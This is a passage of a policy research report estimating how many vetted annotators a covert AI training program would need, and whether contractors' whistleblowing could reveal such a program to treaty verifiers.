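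A newer advertisement, Scale AI's *Strategic Projects Lead, Public Sector*, is for a Washington-based manager of hacking-related data. The manager must hold a Top Secret clearance and would oversee an "in-house expert data workforce." The job requires an understanding of RLHF and verifiable rewards, so government customers seem to be buying the same kinds of training data as commercial developers.

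Demand has grown quickly. Axios' *Scale AI strikes deal with Pentagon* (2025) reported an agreement worth up to $100 million, starting with a $40.7 million project to supply data. Eight months later, *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership to $500 Million* (Harris, 2026) announced that the Pentagon had raised the ceiling fivefold. Scale also has an Army contract for image labeling and generative AI data. Jamison (2025) puts its value at $99.5 million and notes that the Army received 11 bids.

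Scale's work is good evidence that a vendor can run RLHF in-house with vetted employees, but weaker evidence that a few dozen people could train a frontier model. Llama 3 was already a capable assistant when Scale started, and Meta had paid for the human work behind it. The military writers added specialist knowledge and a style that officers would recognize.

### Labeling images and judging answers

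Most public evidence about vetted annotation concerns images, which are much faster to label than expert tasks are to write. In a small trial for the Department of Homeland Security (ANC Group, 2021), two groups of annotators averaged 1.2 and 1.7 minutes per image, and both were about 90 percent accurate. In a year, one person could label 80,000 images at 1.5 minutes each, but could write only 400 expert tasks at five hours each.

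Image labeling also has more definite answers. An aircraft in a photograph either is or isn't a bomber, so a supervisor can check new staff against examples with known labels. That makes it practical to train people from scratch. A quality-control analyst at Enabled said that some annotators had brought their error rate below 5 percent within three months. Training a physician takes years, so a program that needs medical feedback has to find and vet people who are already physicians.

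Image labels also last longer than preference comparisons, which go out of date with the model version they came from. A correct outline of a ship remains correct when a developer replaces the model, though new sensors or new ships create more work. A team like Enabled's can therefore work through a long queue of images at a steady pace, while people who rate a language model have to follow its training schedule.

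### The time and cost of vetting

Salaries would be a minor expense. Paying 100 specialists $174,000 each, the top of the annual salary range for Scale's hacking-data manager, would cost $17.4 million a year, less than 2 percent of the $1 billion that a major developer reportedly spent on human data in 2025.

Vetting takes longer than hiring. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* notes that a standard US government background check can take months or even years and may include a polygraph test and interviews with friends and family. Enabled could ask recruits to start the following Tuesday only because it had lined them up while it waited for the contract. Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) found that American hiring and clearance procedures are poorly suited to bringing in outside AI experts quickly. Vetting also discourages some applicants,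 and RAND concluded that it directly affects recruitment and retention. If a program that requires vetting loses a rater mid-project, it can't replace that person within days, as Mercor can.

The people who build the model may be harder to vet than the people who rate it. Just Security cites an estimate that, as of July 2023, roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad. An American program that accepted only people with simple backgrounds would lose many of its best research candidates. It would find raters much more easily, since Scale filled most of its St. Louis jobs with local people who had never worked in AI. A Chinese program would have a larger domestic pool of researchers.

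### Researchers as raters

A developer could also ask its own researchers to rate answers and write tasks. They already have access to the model, understand what it is supposed to do and can notice when a grading rule rewards the wrong behavior. Nobody else would have to learn about the project. A verifier would have fewer potential witnesses, but each would know far more than a contractor does.

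DeepSeek credited about 465 people with research and engineering on V4.1-Flash. If each spent a tenth of a 2,000-hour year on data, they would contribute 93,000 hours, as much as 46 full-time annotators. The same hours would be lost to their other work, which is a large loss when so few people can advance frontier AI. They may also dislike the work, as Meta's engineers did.

Researchers judge code, mathematics and experiments well but are less reliable on medicine, law or military logistics. They also share habits and tastes that the model may learn. A developer that used only its researchers as raters would probably get an assistant that is strong at programming but mediocre at law. DeepSeek seems to have wanted more variety, since it used to credit a separate group for annotation.

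### Data bought before an agreement

Developers already own large stocks of human data. A developer that spent $1 billion in a year may have bought as much work as a staff of 92, as in the earlier examples, could do in 42 years. Even if only a tenth of that data suited a later secret project, it would replace more than four years of the staff's work. But vendors might still have records of what they sold.

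The stock loses value as the model improves. Under DeepSeek's reinforcement learning method, a question teaches the model nothing if all 16 attempts at it are right or all 16 are wrong. If the model has probability p of answering correctly, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all 16 are right is:

p¹⁶

The chance that all 16 attempts are correct is negligible for a question the model gets right half the time. It rises to 19 percent if the model gets the question right 90 percent of the time, and to 85 percent if it does so 99 percent of the time, so the developer would waste most of its computing on that last question. A question the model gets right 1 percent of the time will usually produce 16 failures now, but it becomes useful once the model improves. A stock with plenty of questions beyond the current model's ability will therefore last longer than one made up of its recent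 mistakes.

Training questions can quickly become too easy for a model. In a single training run, R1-Zero went from failing most questions in a mathematics competition to solving most of them, so by the end it would have learned much less from questions of that difficulty.

Other kinds of data stay useful for different lengths of time. Comparisons of a model's own answers probably lose much of their value within months at the current pace of development. Ideal answers remain useful until the model can write better ones. Rubrics may last for years, because a developer can apply them to any model's answers, but they stop being informative when every answer gets full marks. A simulated office remains useful until the model can do all its tasks or its software becomes obsolete. These lifetimes are rough guesses, since developers don't publish tests of old data on new models.

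An agreement could slow this aging. A covert program with few chips would improve its model more slowly than today's companies do, so its data would stay challenging for longer. Scher suggests that inspectors look for prohibited improvements in the training data used on declared chips, and that governments try to stop important data from spreading. Neither measure would reveal what data an undeclared data center was using.

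### The Manhattan Project

The best-known large secret workforce is the one that built the American atomic bomb during the Second World War. At its peak, the project employed nearly 129,000 people, according to AI Frontiers, including construction workers, administrators and soldiers as well as scientists. Most of them did not know they were helping to build a bomb. The FBI checked their backgrounds, and managers kept working groups apart. At the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, staff lived on site under close surveillance and could discuss their work only with their closest colleagues.

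Data contractors already work under a milder version of these rules. The Manhattan Project shows that such restrictions can keep most workers ignorant of a project's purpose, even when the workforce is enormous. But they failed to keep the bomb secret from a determined rival. The Soviet Union learned about it from spies, including Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who knew what the project was for.

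Annotation differs from work on the Manhattan Project in two ways. A bricklayer could work on a uranium plant without learning any physics, but a rater has to know what a good answer looks like. If the task is to improve an AI system's research on AI, the instructions reveal much of the purpose. There is also less reason to divide the human work on a model so finely, because a hundred annotators would be less than a thousandth of the Manhattan Project's workforce, and a government could vet all of them to the standard it uses for researchers.

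Recruiting people to an isolated town would be harder today. Dean Ball of George Mason University told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would join a startup instead. Sella Nevo, who led a RAND study on protecting AI models, thinks only the small groups working directly with a frontier model's parameters would need the strictest security. Raters usually need access only to the model's answers, not its parameters.

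Human data work also has no equivalent of the Manhattan Project's factories and towns, since it needs little more than an office. Scher regards data centers and chips as the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and on keeping more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, together outside a monitored facility. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the permitted amount of computing, while the human work added for R1 may have taken only ten people working for a year. A verifier looking for a similar project would be more likely to find the chips than the annotators.

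### A minimum workforce

The estimates below assume that the program starts from a capable pretrained model, uses machines wherever they can generate or grade the work, and has a year, in which each person works 2,000 hours. They exclude the researchers and engineers who run the training, and they don't assume that the resulting model matches the best commercial ones.

An expert task takes five hours, or eight in the upper case for the consumer product. Checking a worked solution takes 30 minutes, and labeling an image takes 1.5 minutes. A comparison takes 30 minutes for the research assistant, 15 minutes for the military model, and between 5 and 30 minutes for the consumer product. The last column adds 25% for review and management.

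| Aim | Lower case | Upper case | Full-time people for a year | With review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research assistant | 2,000 expert tasks, 5,000 solutions to check | 10,000 expert tasks, 100,000 comparisons | 6 to 50 | 8 to 60 |
| Military language model | 5,000 expert tasks, 100,000 comparisons | 20,000 expert tasks, 400,000 comparisons | 25 to 100 | 30 to 125 |
| Military model that also recognizes objects in images | The same, plus 2 million images | The same, plus 20 million images | 50 to 350 | 60 to 440 |
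| Broad consumer product | 20,000 expert tasks, 3 million comparisons | 50,000 expert tasks, 3 million comparisons | 175 to 950 | 220 to 1,200 |

The task counts are judgments, and the true minimum could easily be a few times higher or lower. The resulting workforce estimates roughly match the known cases. The lower end for a research assistant is close to the estimate of ten people for R1. Scale's team of more than 20 military writers is near the lower end for a military language model, and Enabled's 150 employees and Scale's 250 in St. Louis fall within the range for a system that also handles images.

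Finishing in three months would take four times as many people, or about 30 to 240 for the research assistant. If data bought earlier covered half the work, the program would need only half the staff.

A consumer product needs enough raters to cover its range of languages and subjects, even if fewer people could work the total hours. Two raters for each of 40 languages and two for each of 100 professions would come to 280 people. Most would work part time, but each would take as long to vet as a full-time employee.

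The AI research assistant is the case where a program might hire no annotators. The lower estimate is 12,500 hours before review, or 27 hours over the year for each member of a technical staff the size of DeepSeek's. Even the upper estimate would take each of them 215 hours, about a tenth of their working time.

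## Would contractors' reports expose a covert program?

Contractors can expose a covert program only if it hires them. A program that hired thousands through a commercial vendor would run more risk of exposure, but perhaps less than the size of its workforce suggests. If 1 percent of 5,000 contractors know something revealing, and each of those 50 has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one informed report that year is about 5 percent. Contractors' reports are more likely to help inspectors who already have other evidence than to reveal a program on their own.

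### What verification researchers expect from people

Baker and colleagues describe three layers of verification that depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. All three rely on the difficulty of keeping a secret in a large group. Whistleblowers reveal violations on purpose, while people in interviews may reveal them by lying badly. Intelligence agencies can work without the suspected state's cooperation. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work.

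In the whistleblower program that Baker and colleagues describe, a state would regularly send relevant employees to a building that the verifier controls. The program doesn't depend on secure messaging, because a state can film its employees or tamper with their computers. All visits could be the same length, so that nobody could identify an informant by how long the meeting lasted. The verifier could also show employees what their employer had declared about their work and ask whether it was accurate. An employee who didn't know that the work broke an agreement might still notice a false declaration.

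Baker and colleagues warn that a violator could defeat these methods by using a small group of well-vetted people and watching them closely. But even if AI takes over all the engineering, they expect some people to remain, such as senior managers and data center maintenance staff.

Scher is more optimistic about whistleblowers. His catalog of 28 ways to verify limits on AI research includes eight aimed at covert projects. He ranks these eight by an informal judgment of costs and benefits, and puts whistleblowers first, ahead of intelligence gathering, interviews and international search warrants. He concludes that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which Scher co-wrote in 2024, also predicted that whistleblower programs and interviews would work well.

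Harack, Trager and colleagues are less hopeful in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report. They assume that whistleblowing can help in fairly open settings, such as academic research in open societies, but not against militaries or secret government projects. A government could hide the forbidden work from everyone who meets the verifier, choose loyal staff, or threaten workers' families. The verifier might protect informants by collecting a single yes or no from each person and publishing only the total, but people might still say nothing if they feared that the government would punish the whole group.

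Scher also co-authored the Oxford report, although its authors don't all endorse every claim in it. The two positions can be reconciled because Scher compares whistleblowers with other ways of finding secret projects, and the best of several unreliable methods can still miss most of the projects.

Neither Baker and colleagues nor Scher lists data contractors as possible witnesses, and Harack and colleagues' discussion of whistleblowers and interviews doesn't mention them. Baker and colleagues' list is otherwise broad and includes researchers, officials, data center builders, chip suppliers, and finance and procurement staff. They mention human feedback only as a type of data, and point out that smaller AI projects use it too. Leaving contractors out is reasonable if they know nothing useful, but the list includes data center builders, and an electrician at a data center may not know what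 the chips are for either. The procurement staff on the list would know about payments to a data vendor, so they could confirm a contractor's story.

### The chance of at least one report

If each person who knows about a violation independently has probability p of reporting it in a given year, and n people know, the chance of at least one report is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 5,000 people knew about a covert program and each had an independent 0.1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 99 percent. This figure depends as much on each person's chance of reporting as on the number of people, and that individual chance is very hard to measure.

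Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated p from three secrets that came out: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance program; the Tuskegee study, in which health officials withheld penicillin from men with syphilis; and unsound forensic work at the FBI. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least a 50 percent chance of coming out by the time it did. This gave a minimum p of about 0.0004 percent a year for PRISM and Tuskegee and 0.025 percent for the FBI.

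These estimates are deliberately low because Grimes counted everyone who might have known. For PRISM he used the agency's entire staff of 30,000. If only 300 people had known, the same calculation would give 0.04 percent. For the FBI he used 500 forensic staff. If only the 28 hair analysts at the center of the scandal had known, it would give 0.4 percent. A rate of 0.1 percent is therefore plausible for people who understand what they are hiding, but far too high for everyone in the organization.

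The table applies the simple formula to groups of different sizes. The sizes 10 and 125 are roughly the lower and upper limits of the earlier estimate for a vetted workforce on a narrow system, and 465 is the number of researchers and engineers DeepSeek credited on V4.1-Flash.

| People who know | p = 0.0004% | p = 0.025% | p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.004% | 0.2% | 1% |
| 50 | 0.02% | 1% | 5% |
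| 125 | 0.05% | 3% | 12% |
| 465 | 0.2% | 11% | 37% |
| 5,000 | 2% | 71% | 99% |

Contractors add little to the chance of a report if few of them know about the program. If each person who knows has a 0.1 percent chance of reporting it within a year, a technical staff of 465 has a 37 percent chance of producing at least one report in that time. Adding 50 informed contractors raises the chance to 40 percent.

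Grimes's own model gives lower figures for large groups. It treats the formula's result, which can't exceed one, as the average number of leaks per year, so the chance of a leak in the first year can't exceed 63 percent however many people know. That limit is hard to justify for a group of thousands.

Turnover makes a report more likely over time. Grimes (2016) acknowledged in *Correction* that the original equation works only when the number of people stays constant. Suppose a covert program replaces all its contractors every year and 50 in each group know something, so that 150 people know after three years. If former contractors remain as likely to report as current ones, the chance of at least one report in that time is 26 percent, compared with 14 percent if the same 50 people had stayed.

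Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, criticizes the whole approach. Nobody can count the secrets that never came out, so estimates based on exposed ones may understate how well people keep secrets. Organizations also divide up knowledge to limit the damage from any one leak. Many secrets need to last only until the people keeping them have what they want, which would be true of a program that aimed to finish a model before anyone could stop it.

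If the chance of a report is 5 percent a year, a verifier would wait an average of 20 years for the first one. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) found that ongoing wrongdoing typically lasted about three years in cases where the end date was known. A covert AI program could accomplish a great deal in three years.

### Shared beliefs and false reports

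The formula assumes that each person's decision to report is independent of everyone else's. Grimes's later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, makes the same assumption. But contractors on one project read the same instructions, sign similar contracts and hear the same account of what the client wants. If that account is a convincing lie, it may deceive all of them.

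Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the cover story fails, in which case each of the 5,000 contractors has a 1 percent chance of reporting the project. Otherwise, nobody suspects anything. Overall, each contractor has a 0.1 percent chance of reporting. If contractors reported independently at that rate, the chance of at least one report would be 99 percent, but here it is only 10 percent. Doubling the number of contractors would make almost no difference, because at least one report is already nearly certain if the cover story fails.

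Contractors may also stay silent because they expect a colleague to speak up, but the first public report may encourage others to come forward.

A government can also choose how many people to involve. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026), a mathematical model of concealment in Britain's health service, predicts that people hiding wrongdoing recruit only as many others as they need, because each extra person makes discovery more likely. A covert program would therefore have good reason to replace outside contractors with vetted staff wherever it could. In the same model, an amnesty for participants who confess makes each of them more likely to talk, and concealment becomes unsafe for the largest groups first. A verifier could offer immunity to contractors who had worked on a banned project, including those who had suspected what it was.

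False reports would probably outnumber true ones. If 200,000 people do data work worldwide and one in 10,000 mistakenly reports a violation each year, the verifier would receive 20 false reports a year. It would expect the 50 informed contractors in the earlier example to make one true report every 20 years, or one for every 400 false ones. Many of the false reports would be honest mistakes. For example, a contractor who writes virology questions for a permitted safety test could easily think the client was building a weapon.

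The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays for information that leads to large fines, received about 24,980 tips in fiscal year 2024 and rewarded 47 whistleblowers, according to Beri and Baker. Many of the other tips may have been accurate but minor, so these figures don't measure the rate of false reports. But a popular program has many tips to sort. Beri and Baker cite a staff of 30 to 50 for this work, or roughly 500 to 830 tips per person each year.

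A hostile government could also send false reports to overwhelm the verifier or to get inspectors into a rival's laboratories. Baker and colleagues suggest paying whistleblowers only when the verifier can confirm their claims independently. This would discourage people from inventing stories for money, but it wouldn't deter a government.

### What contractors have disclosed so far

Contractors often talk despite their confidentiality agreements, as the reports in The Verge, Business Insider and 404 Media show. They have also sued vendors over pay and employment status.

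Most of the contractors' complaints have been about pay, monitoring and projects that ended without warning, but the disclosures about Project Lily were about the privacy of ChatGPT's users.

This record shows that confidentiality agreements don't reliably silence a large workforce, and that outsiders can find contractors who will talk. It is weaker evidence that contractors would report a treaty violation. They know firsthand when a vendor cuts their pay and may gain from complaining, but they would have to infer a treaty violation from fragments and could lose their income by reporting it. Accusing a government is also much more dangerous than accusing a startup. In many of these cases a reporter was already asking questions, whereas the formula above is about people who come forward on their own.

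Project Maven is the closest precedent for a government project that hid its purpose from contractors, and the people who labeled its images are not known to have protested as Google's employees did. Edward Snowden was a contractor when he exposed PRISM, but he had access to documents describing the program, access that people who rate chatbot answers lack.

Beri and Baker's cases also suggest that how much people know matters more than how many are involved. They randomly sampled 30 people from lists of notable whistleblowers since 1970. At least 90 percent worked for the organization responsible, and at least 90 percent knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. About 80 percent of the insiders were mid-level employees or executives. At least two-thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the problem. If contractors behaved similarly, their main difficulty would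 be discovering that anything was wrong.

The sample includes only people who succeeded in reporting, and it overrepresents famous cases. It therefore leaves out people who saw a small part of something, told an official and heard nothing more. Contractors may be more common in that group.

At least 87 percent of the whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive, and at least a third also held a grudge. Contractors whose pay has just fallen may have a grudge too, which could make them more willing to report but less convincing when they do. Money was a motive in 27 percent of cases, though few of the whistleblowers had access to a formal reward. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines it collects, but a government that breaks an AI agreement may never pay a fine, so the verifier would need its own fund for rewards. A $1 million reward would equal 25 years of full-time pay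 at $20 an hour.

### Legal protection for contractors and employees

Whistleblowers have good reason to want protection. Between 57 and 67 percent of those in Beri and Baker's sample suffered retaliation, and at least 13 percent received death threats. The main laws differ in whether they protect contractors at all:

| Law | Employees | Contractors | Main gap for a covert program |
|---|---|---|---|
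| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers' employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | No | Excludes vendor staff as well as contractors |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US bill introduced in 2025 | Yes | Yes | Only a proposal |
| European Union whistleblower directive | Yes | Yes, including the self-employed and people working for subcontractors | Leaves rules on classified information in place |
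| Chinese law | Some protection for reports to domestic authorities | Some, for the same reports | Treats giving state secrets to foreigners as a serious crime |

SB 53 would do almost nothing for the people in this report, because its whistleblower rules apply to the developer and its own staff. An older California law protects employees who report illegal conduct, but not independent contractors. Some contractors have argued in court that vendors should have classified them as employees. Even if they won, they would usually be employees of the vendor, so SB 53's whistleblower rules still wouldn't cover them.

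The European directive has the widest coverage of the laws in force. The EU's AI Act extends the directive to breaches of its own rules, but excludes systems built solely for military, defense or national security purposes. A contractor who exposed a company's illegal product would therefore have much better protection than one who exposed a secret military model.

In China, regulators encourage insiders to report certain offenses, such as selling unsafe food, and sometimes reward those who do. These reports go to the Chinese government, so they would be useless against a program the government itself was running. A contractor who went to a foreign inspector instead could face a long prison sentence if the authorities considered the information a state secret.

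Confidentiality agreements are less of an obstacle in the United States than many contractors probably think. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives contractors and employees immunity when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. But the act refers to federal, state and local officials, so it might not cover a report to an international inspector. Breaking a treaty is also not necessarily a crime under domestic law. A treaty would work better if each party made violations illegal, named the verifier as a lawful recipient of reports and required vendors to tell contractors this at sign-up.

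Protection against dismissal does little for contractors who have no guaranteed work. A vendor can stop offering tasks to someone it suspects of reporting, and because projects often end without explanation, the contractor would struggle to prove retaliation. The proposed American law would at least give contractors a right to complain, but they would still need evidence of retaliation.

A contractor in India who worked through an American vendor for a Chinese developer would have to find out which of three countries' laws applied. Beri and Baker suggest S visas, which the United States grants to some foreign informants, while Scher proposes asylum for whistleblowers and their families. Harack and colleagues mention permanent sanctuary in a third country. No government is likely to offer any of these to everyone with a suspicion, so contractors would have to risk reporting before knowing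 whether they qualified.

### Following up a weak report

Inspectors can respond to a report in stages. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the verifier can investigate the organization or site more closely, then ask to see more sensitive information. In an emergency, it could demand that the state switch off some or all of its AI data centers during the investigation, though the shutdown would have a high economic cost.

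A contractor might report that an unnamed client has spent three months buying problems in AI chip design, a subject the agreement restricts. Inspectors would start with details that someone else could check, such as the vendor, the project's code name, the dates, the wording of the instructions and a record of payment. If the agreement required developers to declare their data purchases, inspectors could look for a matching project. They could also let the contractor review the relevant declarations, as Baker and colleagues propose for developers' employees. A match might show that the work was permitted. If there were no match, inspectors could ask the vendor about that specific project.

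Vendor staff are the obvious people to ask next, because they are few and usually know who the client is. Half-hour interviews with Mercor's 400 or so employees would take about 200 hours, compared with 15,000 hours for its 30,000 active contractors. Inspectors could start with the handful of employees who managed the project and compare their answers with the vendor's records.

If the client turned out to be an unfamiliar company, payments might show who was behind it. Scher suggests using financial intelligence to look for chip rentals and hiring, and the same methods could trace money sent to a data vendor. Evidence from separate sources can turn a weak suspicion into a serious one. The multipliers below are invented to show how this works:

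| Evidence | How many times likelier with a covert program than without | Estimated chance of a covert program |
|---|---|---|
| Before any report | — | 1% |
| A contractor's report | 3 | 3% |
| Payments from a company with no declared AI work | 5 | 13% |
| Undeclared chip purchases by the same company | 10 | 60% |

The calculation is valid only if each piece of evidence adds something new. Ten contractors who all misunderstood the same instructions would provide little more evidence than one. A lawful military project might also explain both the odd payments and the contractor's suspicions. A probability of 60 percent could justify an inspection, though it would not prove a violation. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice inspections of any facility, with no right of refusal, but no state has yet requested such an inspection. Scher recommends a similar rule for AI.

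An open report can help even when a government already has better evidence. Harack and colleagues describe a dilemma in which a state learns of a violation through espionage but won't reveal what it knows, because that could expose its source. A contractor's report could give the verifier a public reason to ask about the violation.

Even a program that avoids vendors has to recruit specialists, and some of the people it approaches may refuse. Those who refuse would know less than those who accept, but they would be outside the program's surveillance and free of its contracts. Hagen quotes research on accounting fraud that makes a similar point about people conspirators try to recruit. Scher also proposes sting operations in which investigators pose as recruiters for a secret project to catch researchers willing to join. Investigators could do the same with data specialists, and specialists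 who knew this might report a genuine offer from a covert program because they suspected a trap.
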